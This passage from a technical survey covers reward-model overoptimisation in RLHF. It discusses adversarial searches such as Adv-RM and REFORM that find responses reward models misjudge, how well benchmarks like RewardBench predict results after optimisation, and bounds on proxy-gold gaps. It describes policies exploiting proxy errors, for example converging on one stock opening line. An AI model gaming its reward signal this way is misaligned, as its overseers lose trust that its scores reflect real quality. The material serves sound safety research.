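The harmfulness check could also count a sensible refusal as having left its class, because it compares the new response with the one that labellers originally preferred, even if that response complied with a harmful request. In one published example, a user asks for help with a cyberattack, and both the preferred and rejected responses comply. The rejected response scored 2.1, while REFORM's new response, a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals, scored −1.2, although most people would probably prefer the refusal.

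### What retraining on REFORM's failures changed

Pathmanathan and Huang generated new responses for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work found that such pairs strongly influence a reward model. They describe a filter that keeps only responses that reverse the ranking. Yet both data sets grew by 10%, the increase expected if each selected pair gained two new responses and the filter removed none.

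After retraining from scratch, accuracy on unedited test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the drops may be due to chance. Training the existing BeaverTails reward model further on only the new pairs, as a shortcut, lowered its accuracy to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

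For the robustness test, a 70B Llama model edited responses by making them wordier or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. These edits usually lowered the retrained model's accuracy less than the original model's, though capitalisation was an exception. Pathmanathan and Huang put the average improvement at 35% to 45%. These results are better evidence of robustness than a fall in the search's own success rate would be, because a different process produced the edits. But the search had also found misspellings and odd capitals, so the test covers faults similar to those in the new training data.

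### Why the guiding score can't report the result

A search that uses noisy gold readings tends to select responses whose reading errors exaggerate the gap. Suppose the proxy is perfect, so the true gap is zero for every response, and each gold reading contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Noise alone then produces a largest apparent gap that averages 1.5 among 10 candidates, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000. If a researcher searched 1,000 candidates and used the winner's original reading, they would report a gap of about 3.2, but a fresh gold reading of the same response would give a gap of zero on average.

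The effect doesn't disappear when the proxy really does make mistakes. If the true gaps are also normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation τ, the expected true gap of a response with apparent gap A is

A × τ²/(τ² + 1).

For the winner among 1,000 candidates, this gives:

| Spread of true gaps (τ) | Average apparent gap | Average gap on a fresh reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
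| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |

The reported gold score therefore must not be the one that guided the search. After picking a winner from 1,000 candidates with one reading each, a researcher can collect 25 new readings of that response and average them, which reduces the standard error to 0.2. Doing this for every candidate would take 25,000 readings.

Repeated scoring removes only random noise. A fixed reward model always gives the same response the same score, so rescoring with it can't reveal its errors. The new score has to come from a different judge, which may still share errors with the model that guided the search.

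Adv-RM and REFORM both follow the rule of keeping the gold score out of the search. In Adv-RM, r₂ guides the search, and the gold model or human judges evaluate the result. From four attempts on a prompt, Adv-RM kept the one with the highest r₁ − λ·r₂ rather than the one with the worst gold score. REFORM searches without a gold score and uses Gemini and GPT-4 afterwards to evaluate the results.

A candidate selected for its high score can score even higher when re-evaluated. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search over reward functions for simulated agents. On re-evaluation, every finalist from an evolutionary algorithm scored lower, as expected from selection on noise, but every finalist from a random search with the same budget scored higher. Chance or some difference between the evaluations must also have played a part. The paper labels this comparison exploratory.

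### A lower bound for one search

When an independent label confirms a failure, its gap is a lower bound on the largest gap among all inputs that satisfy the constraint. A wider search space, a looser constraint or a bigger budget could raise that bound, as REFORM's limit on tokens shows.

A search that finds nothing gives no corresponding upper bound. Adv-RM stopped succeeding after two rounds of retraining, which showed that the new reward model withstood Adv-RM, but a different search might still have succeeded. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen process reward model resisted a search for harmful token strings and then failed completely when a policy trained against it. Adv-RM is also known to be weak at finding bad responses that r₁ and r₂ both overrate, because its objective does little to steer the search toward them.

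Adversarial examples are also largely specific to the reward model they were found on. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on the Skywork model transferred only weakly, and attacks on the two Nemotron models didn't transfer between them. Pathmanathan and Huang found a weakness involving several languages in a 14B Qwen reward model but not in the Mistral one. If a researcher attacks model A and then tests models A and B on the resulting examples, A will look worse simply because the search targeted it. A fair comparison runs the same search against each model with the same budget.

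A saved set of failures can also become outdated. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* notes that a checker trained on a fixed set of errors often misses unfamiliar or subtler ones, and that this gets worse as the model it checks improves. The paper proposes training the checker against an opponent that keeps changing.

The bound also doesn't show how often failures occur in ordinary sampling. Adv-RM's 100% success rate means that the search produced a failure for every prompt. The rate could be the same even if ordinary sampling produced such failures once in a billion attempts.

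### Would an optimised policy find the same failures?

One argument is that how often a response occurs before optimisation hardly matters, because optimisation is itself a search for high proxy scores. Suppose some kind of response has probability p under the starting policy and outscores everything else by Δ points. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best policy multiplies the odds of this kind of response by e^(Δ/β), so it makes up most of the output once Δ exceeds roughly β·log(1/p). With β = 0.1, a lead of 1.4 points is enough when p is one in a million, and 2.8 points when p is one in a trillion, so rarity is weak protection against a policy that fully optimises its objective.

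Real training stops well short of that ideal, and it can reinforce only the responses it samples. If a run draws 100,000 responses and the probability of the failure stays at one in a million, there is about a 10% chance that the failure appears at all. Training can reach a failure more easily when each small step toward it raises the score than when the failure is isolated. For example, if dropping one comma raises the score slightly, and dropping a second raises it again, small updates can lead to text with no punctuation.

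Pathmanathan and Huang extend this reply by arguing that training stays tied to the base policy, so the proxy won't lead a policy to strange text that the base policy does not produce. This is a good argument about best-of-n, which can return only samples from the base policy. It is too strong for reinforcement learning, because a KL term penalizes unusual text without ruling it out, and a large enough error in the proxy can outweigh the penalty.

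Adv-RM's objective also differs from that of a policy trained on r₁ alone. It requires only an above-average score from r₁, and with λ around 10, lowering r₂ improves the objective far more than raising r₁ further. In the synthetic analysis, r₁ gave the adversarial responses about the same scores as ordinary responses. Training a policy on r₁ alone would therefore do little to favor such responses, even though r₁'s scores for them are badly wrong.

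Bukharin and colleagues tested this fairly directly by training an ordinary policy against the proxy for 150 steps, three times the number that gave the best result. In the synthetic setting, its responses met the standard criterion for a failure on 7.6% of test prompts and the strict one on 1.3%, compared with 100% for Adv-RM. Many were good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Against the three public reward models, people confirmed failures in 18% to 24% of cases. Ordinary optimisation of this length evidently produced far fewer severe failures than the search, though a longer run or a stronger policy might produce more.

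The Adv-RM retraining results, however, suggest that adversarial search finds some of the same failures that ordinary policies do. Adding the adversarial responses to the reward model's training data let ordinary policies train for longer before their performance declined. Retraining might instead have helped by lowering the scores of unusual responses in general. Counting how often the original policies drifted towards the specific faults that Adv-RM found would help distinguish these explanations.

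How a failure is reached matters less when other people choose the inputs. Pathmanathan and Huang mention reward models that rank content, where writers have a reason to look for wording that scores well. These writers face no KL penalty and need not start from any particular policy, so they might also find any failure that a modest search can find.

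## Whether fixed test sets predict the gap after optimisation

A developer choosing among twenty reward models would like to score each one on a fixed set of labelled responses and train a single policy against the best. The alternative is to train a policy against every candidate and compare the results. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this expensive and noisy, and warns that the outcome may depend on choices unrelated to the reward model, such as the training algorithm. A fixed test set can replace this comparison only if the reward models that score well on it also produce better policies.

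To check whether a test set predicts the outcome of optimisation, researchers score many reward models on it, optimise the same starting policy against each one, and correlate the test scores with the gold rewards of the resulting policies. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only the two rankings. The square of Pearson's coefficient, r², is the share of the variation in gold reward that the line accounts for, so a Pearson correlation of 0.87 means an r² of 0.76.

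A high correlation shows that a test ranks reward models usefully, but not how far each proxy will overstate the gold reward. Lowering every policy's gold reward by the same amount would widen the gap and leave the correlation unchanged.

### Selecting responses with best-of-n

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found one of the strongest correlations between benchmark score and performance after optimisation. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, about 70% of them previously unreleased requests from real users. In five of the domains the reward model must pick the one correct response from four, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers tested 113 reward models, then had each one pick the best of 16 responses from an 8B policy on seven public tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The Pearson correlation between benchmark score and average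 result on the seven tests was 0.87.

This is partly because the 113 models ranged widely in quality, and it is easier to separate good reward models from poor ones than to rank the good ones. Best-of-16 is also mild optimisation. By the usual formula, it moves the policy at most 1.8 nats from its starting point, while Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n to 10 nats. The benchmark is therefore good for choosing reward models for light selection, but this result is weak evidence about which ones withstand heavy optimisation.

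Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8B Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of gold and proxy. The outcome was the ratio described earlier, the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy divided by the gain from optimising the gold reward itself. Accuracy on *RewardBench* (2024), the predecessor of RewardBench 2, had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-n. Proxies of similar accuracy still produced quite different gains. These reward models differed only in label noise. Accuracy may be less predictive for public reward models, which also differ in base model and training data.

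For mathematics, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured the gap itself. They took 14 public reward models, used the correctness of the answer as one of their gold rewards, and ran best-of-n up to 1,024 responses, or 5.9 nats. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve to the gold reward, f, and to the proxy reward, g, and defined the degree of overoptimisation as

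γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx,

where x is the square root of the KL divergence and both integrals run from zero to the largest distance reached. If the gold reward averages 0.4 over this range and the proxy stays above it with an average of 0.6, γ is 0.5. The absolute value means that γ also counts places where the proxy understates the gold reward.

Measuring γ took more than 500,000 model calls for each reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that would predict it with less computation. They compared 16 test designs. The best explained 94% of the variation in γ, while one that copied RewardBench's mathematics section explained only 3%.

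### Training with reinforcement learning

Test scores were less predictive for policies trained with PPO. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.61. They also ranked the policies by gold reward and averaged 1/rank for the policy trained on the most accurate proxy. The average was 0.52, about the same as if that policy had always ranked second.

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine public tests, and a comparison policy trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. Low reward model benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results after PPO. But the policies trained with reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all averaged about 60.3.

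The exceptions were reward models that did not match the policy. Some started from a different model than the policy did, and others were trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Policies trained with these reward models did much worse, even when the reward models had top benchmark scores. Even a slight mismatch could cause this. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve a Tulu policy, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Other benchmarks did not predict these failures either. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than download the reward model itself.

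These runs reveal little about overoptimisation, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs. A policy that peaks and then collapses would look the same as one that stays at its peak.

Kim and colleagues found that γ, although measured with best-of-n, explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results. However, the fixed test sets that best tracked γ were not the best predictors of PPO results. One design explained over 83% of the variation, while another that tracked γ with an r² close to 0.9 explained 74%. The researchers attribute this to Goodhart's law, and recommend using γ to check a benchmark rather than as the target for designing one. The difference may also be due to chance, because with only 14 reward models, an observed r² of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from about 0.37 to 0.91.

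### Training with DPO and asking people

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judgment as the gold reward. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Each reward model scored 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. Its top-scoring response to each prompt was paired, as the preferred one, with a rejected response of randomly chosen rank. The researchers trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs with DPO, then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

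A reward model's accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from the same website was the best predictor of the outcome, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. How well it reproduced the overall ranking of the 20 chatbots in those votes had almost no correlation with the outcome, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively. The negative correlation may not hold in general, because the nine reward models were all near the top of RewardBench's leaderboard and differed little there. The largest of the nine, with 340B parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

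With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of metrics and prompt categories, so the highest correlation is probably too high. Both the test votes and the final votes came from users of one website, which gave the test an advantage it would not have for a product with different users.

This experiment also belongs to neither of the previous groups. The policy learned from a fixed set of its own early responses, so it had less opportunity to exploit the reward model than it would in PPO, where the reward model scores new responses throughout training. The researchers point out that other metrics may matter more when the risk of overoptimisation is higher.

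### What made a test set more predictive

Kim and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. The table shows the share of variation in γ that some of their designs explained for one of the two policies, with correctness as the gold reward. A reward model passed an item only if it scored every correct solution above every incorrect one.

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
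| One, written by a person | One from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.18 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three style variants of one GPT-4o solution | 0.21 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

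The top row shows RewardBench's design. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens because people skip steps, while solutions rewritten by GPT-4o averaged 407. A reward model can pass such items by recognising the human style without checking the mathematics. Removing that cue helped a little, but drawing the incorrect solutions from many models helped much more.

The row with style variants shows that three rewordings of one wrong solution predicted γ far less well than three different wrong solutions. Sensitivity to wording, which the reworded test sets described earlier measure, is a real fault in a reward model, but in this experiment a test built around it missed most of what determined the outcome. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, an earlier project by some of the same researchers, also found that comparing one correct solution with many incorrect ones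 made the test more reliable.

The evidence is thinner outside mathematics. Kim and colleagues applied their design to code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. Their design predicted the code results better than RewardBench did. For safety, the r² was not significant, although the rank correlation exceeded 0.6.

Wen and colleagues found a smaller benefit from extra responses. Going from two responses per prompt to five raised the Spearman correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, both within the margin of error. When they held the number of human comparisons fixed, extra responses helped for best-of-n but not noticeably for PPO.

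The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. The most predictive pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which pushes the policy further towards responses with high gold rewards, where the proxy's mistakes then matter most. Sampling the test responses from the policy that would later be optimised did not consistently improve prediction.

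Under best-of-n, test prompts that matched the intended use predicted the outcome better. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for other kinds of prompts. Under PPO this advantage disappeared, and the mathematics correlation was only 0.15. One possible reason is that PPO trains on all the prompts at once, so one kind may affect another.

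Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the human votes slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. That is plausible, but nine reward models are too few to distinguish the two correlations.

### Judges that reason before answering

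A *generative reward model* is a language model that reads two responses and writes which one is better. Some answer at once, and others write out their reasoning first. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared the two kinds as tests and as training signals, using short stories written to a prompt.

The gold judge was a 32B Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, where the story with more votes counted as better. It answered without reasoning and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Proxy judges of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters were then trained on its labels for about 22,000 further pairs of human-written stories. At every size, proxy judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than those that gave only an answer.

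Next, the researchers trained policies of 0.6B to 8B parameters with *online DPO*. At each step the policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, the proxy judge compared them in both orders, and the policy learned from the result unless the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps the researchers saved some stories, and the gold judge later compared these in pairs. The researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, a Bradley–Terry scale on which a lead of 400 points means winning ten times as often as losing.

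| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only judge in peak gold Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals reflect only the sampling of comparisons, not variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each policy once.

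The gold Elo of a 4B policy trained by a 4B reasoning judge peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while its rating by the judge that trained it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. These ratings are from a separate set and aren't comparable with those in the table. They imply that the gold judge would prefer the stories from step 320 about 85% of the time, and the training judge would prefer those from step 460 about 72% of the time. The ratings are noisy, since the gold Elo fell from 577 to 501 in the last ten steps, but the noise is small compared with a fall of 300 points.

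More training could also make a reasoning judge more accurate but worse for training a policy. A 4B judge had an accuracy of 79.2% after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy. Using a larger judge usually helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

The answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO, which rewarded a correct final verdict whatever the reasoning before it. The difference in results could come from the training method, the reasoning or both, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse at training policies. Testing an answer-only judge trained with GRPO would help separate the two effects.

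The gold judge may also have favoured the answer-only side. It had the same model family, answer format and training method as the answer-only proxies, so it may have shared some of their biases. Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model compare the best stories from two of the settings, and it chose the answer-only side's stories in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to even. In the setting with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak opened with the same line. The gold judge, which saw one pair at a time, rated these stories highly, but a reader who saw several would probably be less impressed.

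### Why accuracy can mislead

There is a simple case where accuracy would be enough. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and let s be the gold reward's share of the total variance. A response's expected gold reward is then s times its proxy score, measured from the average. Wen and colleagues computed the relation between s and accuracy numerically, but their integral simplifies to

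accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√s)/π.

At 75% accuracy, s = 0.5, so half of any gain in proxy score is real, and at 90% accuracy the share is about 90%. If proxies behaved like this, two with the same accuracy would overstate the gold reward equally. Wen and colleagues found that they didn't. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as n increased in best-of-n sampling. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as those tested with the first gold model. The proxies' errors must therefore have had some structure that optimisation could exploit.

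Raychev and colleagues show how such structure matters in DPO. Let Δ be the log probability ratio by which the policy favours the truly better response over the worse one, relative to the reference policy. A correct label gives a loss of −log σ(βΔ) and a wrong label gives −log σ(−βΔ). The two losses differ by βΔ, so a wrong label changes the policy's update by β times the gradient of Δ, which differs for every pair. As with the faulty checkers described earlier, systematic mistakes can therefore do more harm than random ones. If a judge wrongly favours stories that open with a certain line, its mistakes all push the policy towards that line. They barely lower the judge's accuracy on human-written stories, because the line is rare there.

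Accuracy also ignores the size of score differences. RewardBench 2 takes these into account with questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the benchmark score depends on whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If a reward model scores "red" far above "green", training will teach the policy to say "red" every time. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) suggests that neglecting calibration contributes to the weak link between benchmark scores and policy performance. But calibration error alone is not a better predictor than accuracy. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, its correlation with the outcome was 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

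The spread of scores also affects how fast a policy learns. Malik and colleagues cite a finding by Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, that a reward model's performance in RLHF depends on the variance of the scores it gives to the policy's responses to a prompt, as well as on accuracy. The basic formula for reinforcement learning shows why. The update for a prompt x is the average, over the policy's responses, of

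(r(x, y) − r̄(x)) × ∇log π(y | x),

where r̄(x) is the average score for that prompt. Suppose one reward model scores four responses 3, 2, 1 and 0, and another scores them 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00. Both rank every pair correctly, but the second produces updates a hundred times smaller. A less accurate reward model with a wider spread could improve the policy more in the same number of steps.

Multiplying all the scores by a hundred would fix this example, but not a reward model whose scores are spread widely on some prompts and narrowly on others. GRPO handles that by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt, but this also magnifies meaningless differences between responses of nearly equal quality. Best-of-n avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores. This may be one reason accuracy, which also depends only on order, predicted results for best-of-n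 better than for PPO.

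## What theory says about carrying a gap from one distribution to another

The correlations in those experiments apply to reward models, policies and prompts like the ones the researchers tried, while a mathematical bound covers every case that meets its assumptions. The bounds below start from an error measured on one distribution and limit the error on another, given some measure of how far apart the two distributions are.

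### The largest density ratio

Let π be the distribution on which a researcher has measured the proxy, and π′ the one that matters, such as the responses of an optimised policy. Let e be the proxy reward minus the gold reward, with both on one scale, and let w = π′/π be the *density ratio*, the number of times likelier a response is under π′ than under π. Averaging |e| under π′ is the same as averaging w·|e| under π, so

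mean of |e| under π′ ≤ (largest w) × (mean of |e| under π).

The proxy-gold gap can't exceed the mean absolute error, so the same limit applies to the gap.

Best-of-n can return a response only if it is among the n draws, so the chance of returning it is at most n times its probability in a single draw. The mean absolute error on best-of-n responses is therefore at most n times the mean absolute error on the starting policy's responses. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the starting policy's error is 0.05, the bound is 0.8 at n = 16. At n = 1,000 it is 50, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1.

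Errors can grow this much. Suppose the proxy is right on 95% of responses and gives the top score of 1 to the other 5%, whose gold reward is 0. Best-of-16 returns one of these whenever it draws at least one, which happens 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56% of the time, so the mean error rises from 0.05 to 0.56. A much lower bound requires an assumption about where the errors are.

If the prompts shift as well, the two ratios multiply. With best-of-16 on prompts that are five times as common in deployment as in the test, the largest ratio can reach 80. If deployment includes inputs that the test distribution never produces, the ratio is infinite, so a test set in English gives no bound for prompts in French.

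### The chi-squared version

The largest ratio may come from a handful of responses that hardly affect the average. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound that uses an average ratio instead:

mean of |e| under π′ ≤ √((1 + χ²) × mean of e² under π).

Here χ², the *chi-squared divergence*, is the mean of (w − 1)² under π, and 1 + χ² is the mean of w under π′. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) rely on this inequality in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, but define χ² with an extra factor of ½.

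For best-of-n without tied scores, 1 + χ² is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. The table compares the bounds for two proxies, each with a mean absolute error of 0.05.

| Errors on the starting policy's responses | n | Largest-ratio bound | Chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 on every response | 16 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 on every response | 1,000 | 50 | 1.1 |
| 1 on 5% of responses, 0 on the rest | 16 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
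| 1 on 5% of responses, 0 on the rest | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0 |

For best-of-n, the chi-squared bound is tighter whenever the mean squared error is less than (2n − 1) times the square of the mean absolute error. This holds when errors have similar sizes on most responses, but it can fail when errors are rare and large. For example, if a proxy is wrong by 1 on one response in a thousand and correct on the rest, the largest-ratio bound is tighter up to n = 500.

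A better proof could not remove the growth with √n, because Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-n earns less gold reward than a better policy by at least √(n × mean squared error), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that every other method using the same samples and proxy scores loses some gold reward in the worst case.

Researchers can also estimate the new error directly, instead of bounding it, by reweighting the test responses by w. This works poorly after heavy selection. As a rule of thumb, N reweighted responses carry about as much information as N/(1 + χ²) ordinary ones. For best-of-1,000, gold labels on 10,000 of the starting policy's responses would carry about as much information as labels on 20 ordinary ones.

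### Low average error and large losses

Lamparth and colleagues cite a result from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) that limiting a reward model's expected error can't in general guarantee low regret. For example, suppose gold rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy is right about every response except one, which it scores 1.1 when the gold reward is 0. If that response has a probability of one in a thousand, the mean absolute error is only 0.0011, but a policy free to maximise the proxy always gives that response.

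The conclusion changes if the developer limits the optimisation. Suppose the developer considers only policies with a density ratio of at most W and picks the one with the highest average proxy reward. The proxy overrates the chosen policy by at most W times the mean absolute error, and it underrates the best allowed policy by at most the same amount. Therefore

gold reward lost ≤ 2 × W × mean absolute error.

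In the example, W = 16 limits the loss to 0.035. For a fixed amount of optimisation, a low error guarantees a low loss, but keeping the same guarantee as optimisation increases requires a smaller error. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 at W = 1,000, the mean absolute error must be below 0.00005. Nobody could verify an error that small with human judges who disagree on a quarter or more of pairs.

High ranking accuracy guarantees even less. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a proxy that gives the same top score to every response in a small set. A selection method that relies on this proxy can't distinguish those responses, so in the worst case, all the true reward is on the ones it picks least often. Because the set is small, few pairs are wrongly ordered. If rewards have no upper limit, the loss can grow without bound while the share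 of wrongly ordered pairs goes to zero.

### Independent noise

These bounds allow for errors in the worst possible places, whereas the earlier model assumes that errors are unrelated to quality. In that model, the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent normal noise, so a response's expected gold reward is its proxy score times the gold reward's share of the proxy score's variance. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, a proxy gain of 2 means an expected gold gain of 1, and the gap grows by 1. This applies to any method that chooses responses by their proxy scores alone, including best-of-n and the ideal policy under a KL penalty. The gap widens as the proxy score rises, but the expected gold reward rises too, because the gold reward's share of the variance is always positive. Independent normal noise therefore can't explain the falling gold curves in Gao and colleagues'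 experiments.

If the noise in the proxy is independent of the gold reward, selecting for high proxy scores can't lower the average gold reward, whatever the noise's distribution. A response with a higher gold reward is at least as likely to pass any proxy threshold as one with a lower gold reward, so the average gold reward of the responses that pass is at least as high as the average for all responses.

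The gold reward can still peak and then fall. Suppose gold reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds 10 points to one response in a thousand regardless of quality. Under best-of-n, the average gold reward is 2.3 at n = 100, 1.4 at n = 1,000 and 0.9 at n = 3,000, because best-of-n becomes more likely to pick an overrated response. The average rises to 1.5 at n = 10,000, because the pool then usually holds about ten overrated responses and best-of-n picks the best of them.

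### Heavy-tailed errors

The gold reward recovers in that example because no error exceeds 10 points. If there is always a larger error to find, it may never recover. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero.

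To construct such a policy, choose a high score t and make responses that score above it occur with probability c/t. This raises the average proxy reward by about c. If those responses had probability p before, the KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·log((c/t)/p). With c = 10, the cost depends on the tail as follows:

| Probability of a score above t | t | New probability | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
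| t⁻³ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| t⁻³ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains 10 points of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while at least 99% of its responses come from the old distribution. If the gold reward is light-tailed, its average hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the theorem doesn't imply that the gold reward falls far below its starting level. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and the researchers think training is more likely to raise the proxy reward and the KL divergence together.

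They also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit if the error and the gold reward are independent and light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit.

This result depends on independence, and it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of gold reward. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with gold rewards between −1 and 1 get normal noise with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest get none. The highest proxy scores then go to mediocre responses with lucky noise. By direct calculation, the average gold reward is 0.74 among responses with proxy scores above 1, and only 0.32 among those above 4. (The paper gives the limit for ever higher thresholds as 0. It is actually 1, because the better of the noisy responses pass more easily. The point stands, since with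 independent noise there would be no limit.)

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4B and 7B parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. The 7B model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none that a policy could exploit with little KL divergence. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

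These results suggest light tails, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues conclude that gold reward probably fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because of errors that depend on quality. So a developer can't rule out overoptimisation by checking that a reward model's scores have light tails.

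### When correlation guarantees an improvement

A chi-squared penalty limits the policies in Kwa and colleagues' construction much more strongly than a KL penalty does. Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to 1% produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues use χ² to bound the gold reward from below. They assume that the proxy and gold rewards have a positive correlation r under the base policy, and that the optimised policy never does anything the base policy couldn't do. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

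gold gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

The proof writes the proxy, in standard units, as r times the gold reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the gold reward under the base policy. Under that policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the new policy can raise its mean by at most √χ². Subtracting the remainder's largest possible contribution leaves the guaranteed gold gain. The errors don't have to be independent or normal.

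Best-of-n with normally distributed proxy scores is a simple test of how useful the bound is. At n = 16, the proxy gain is 1.77 and √χ² is 2.69. A correlation of 0.9 then guarantees a gold gain of 0.66, and any correlation above about 0.76 guarantees some improvement. At n = 1,000, the proxy gain is 3.24 but √χ² is 22.3, so the correlation has to exceed 0.989 to guarantee any improvement. The theorem is therefore informative for light selection with a good proxy, but much less so for heavy optimisation. A developer also needs gold labels on the base policy's responses to estimate the correlation r.

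A developer can use the bound by maximising the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². This doesn't guarantee that the gold reward will rise, but the developer can check whether the right-hand side of the bound is positive. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments. In simulated blood glucose control, training on the proxy without a penalty lowered the true reward from −72.6 to −599.0 (in thousands). The best chi-squared penalty raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward.

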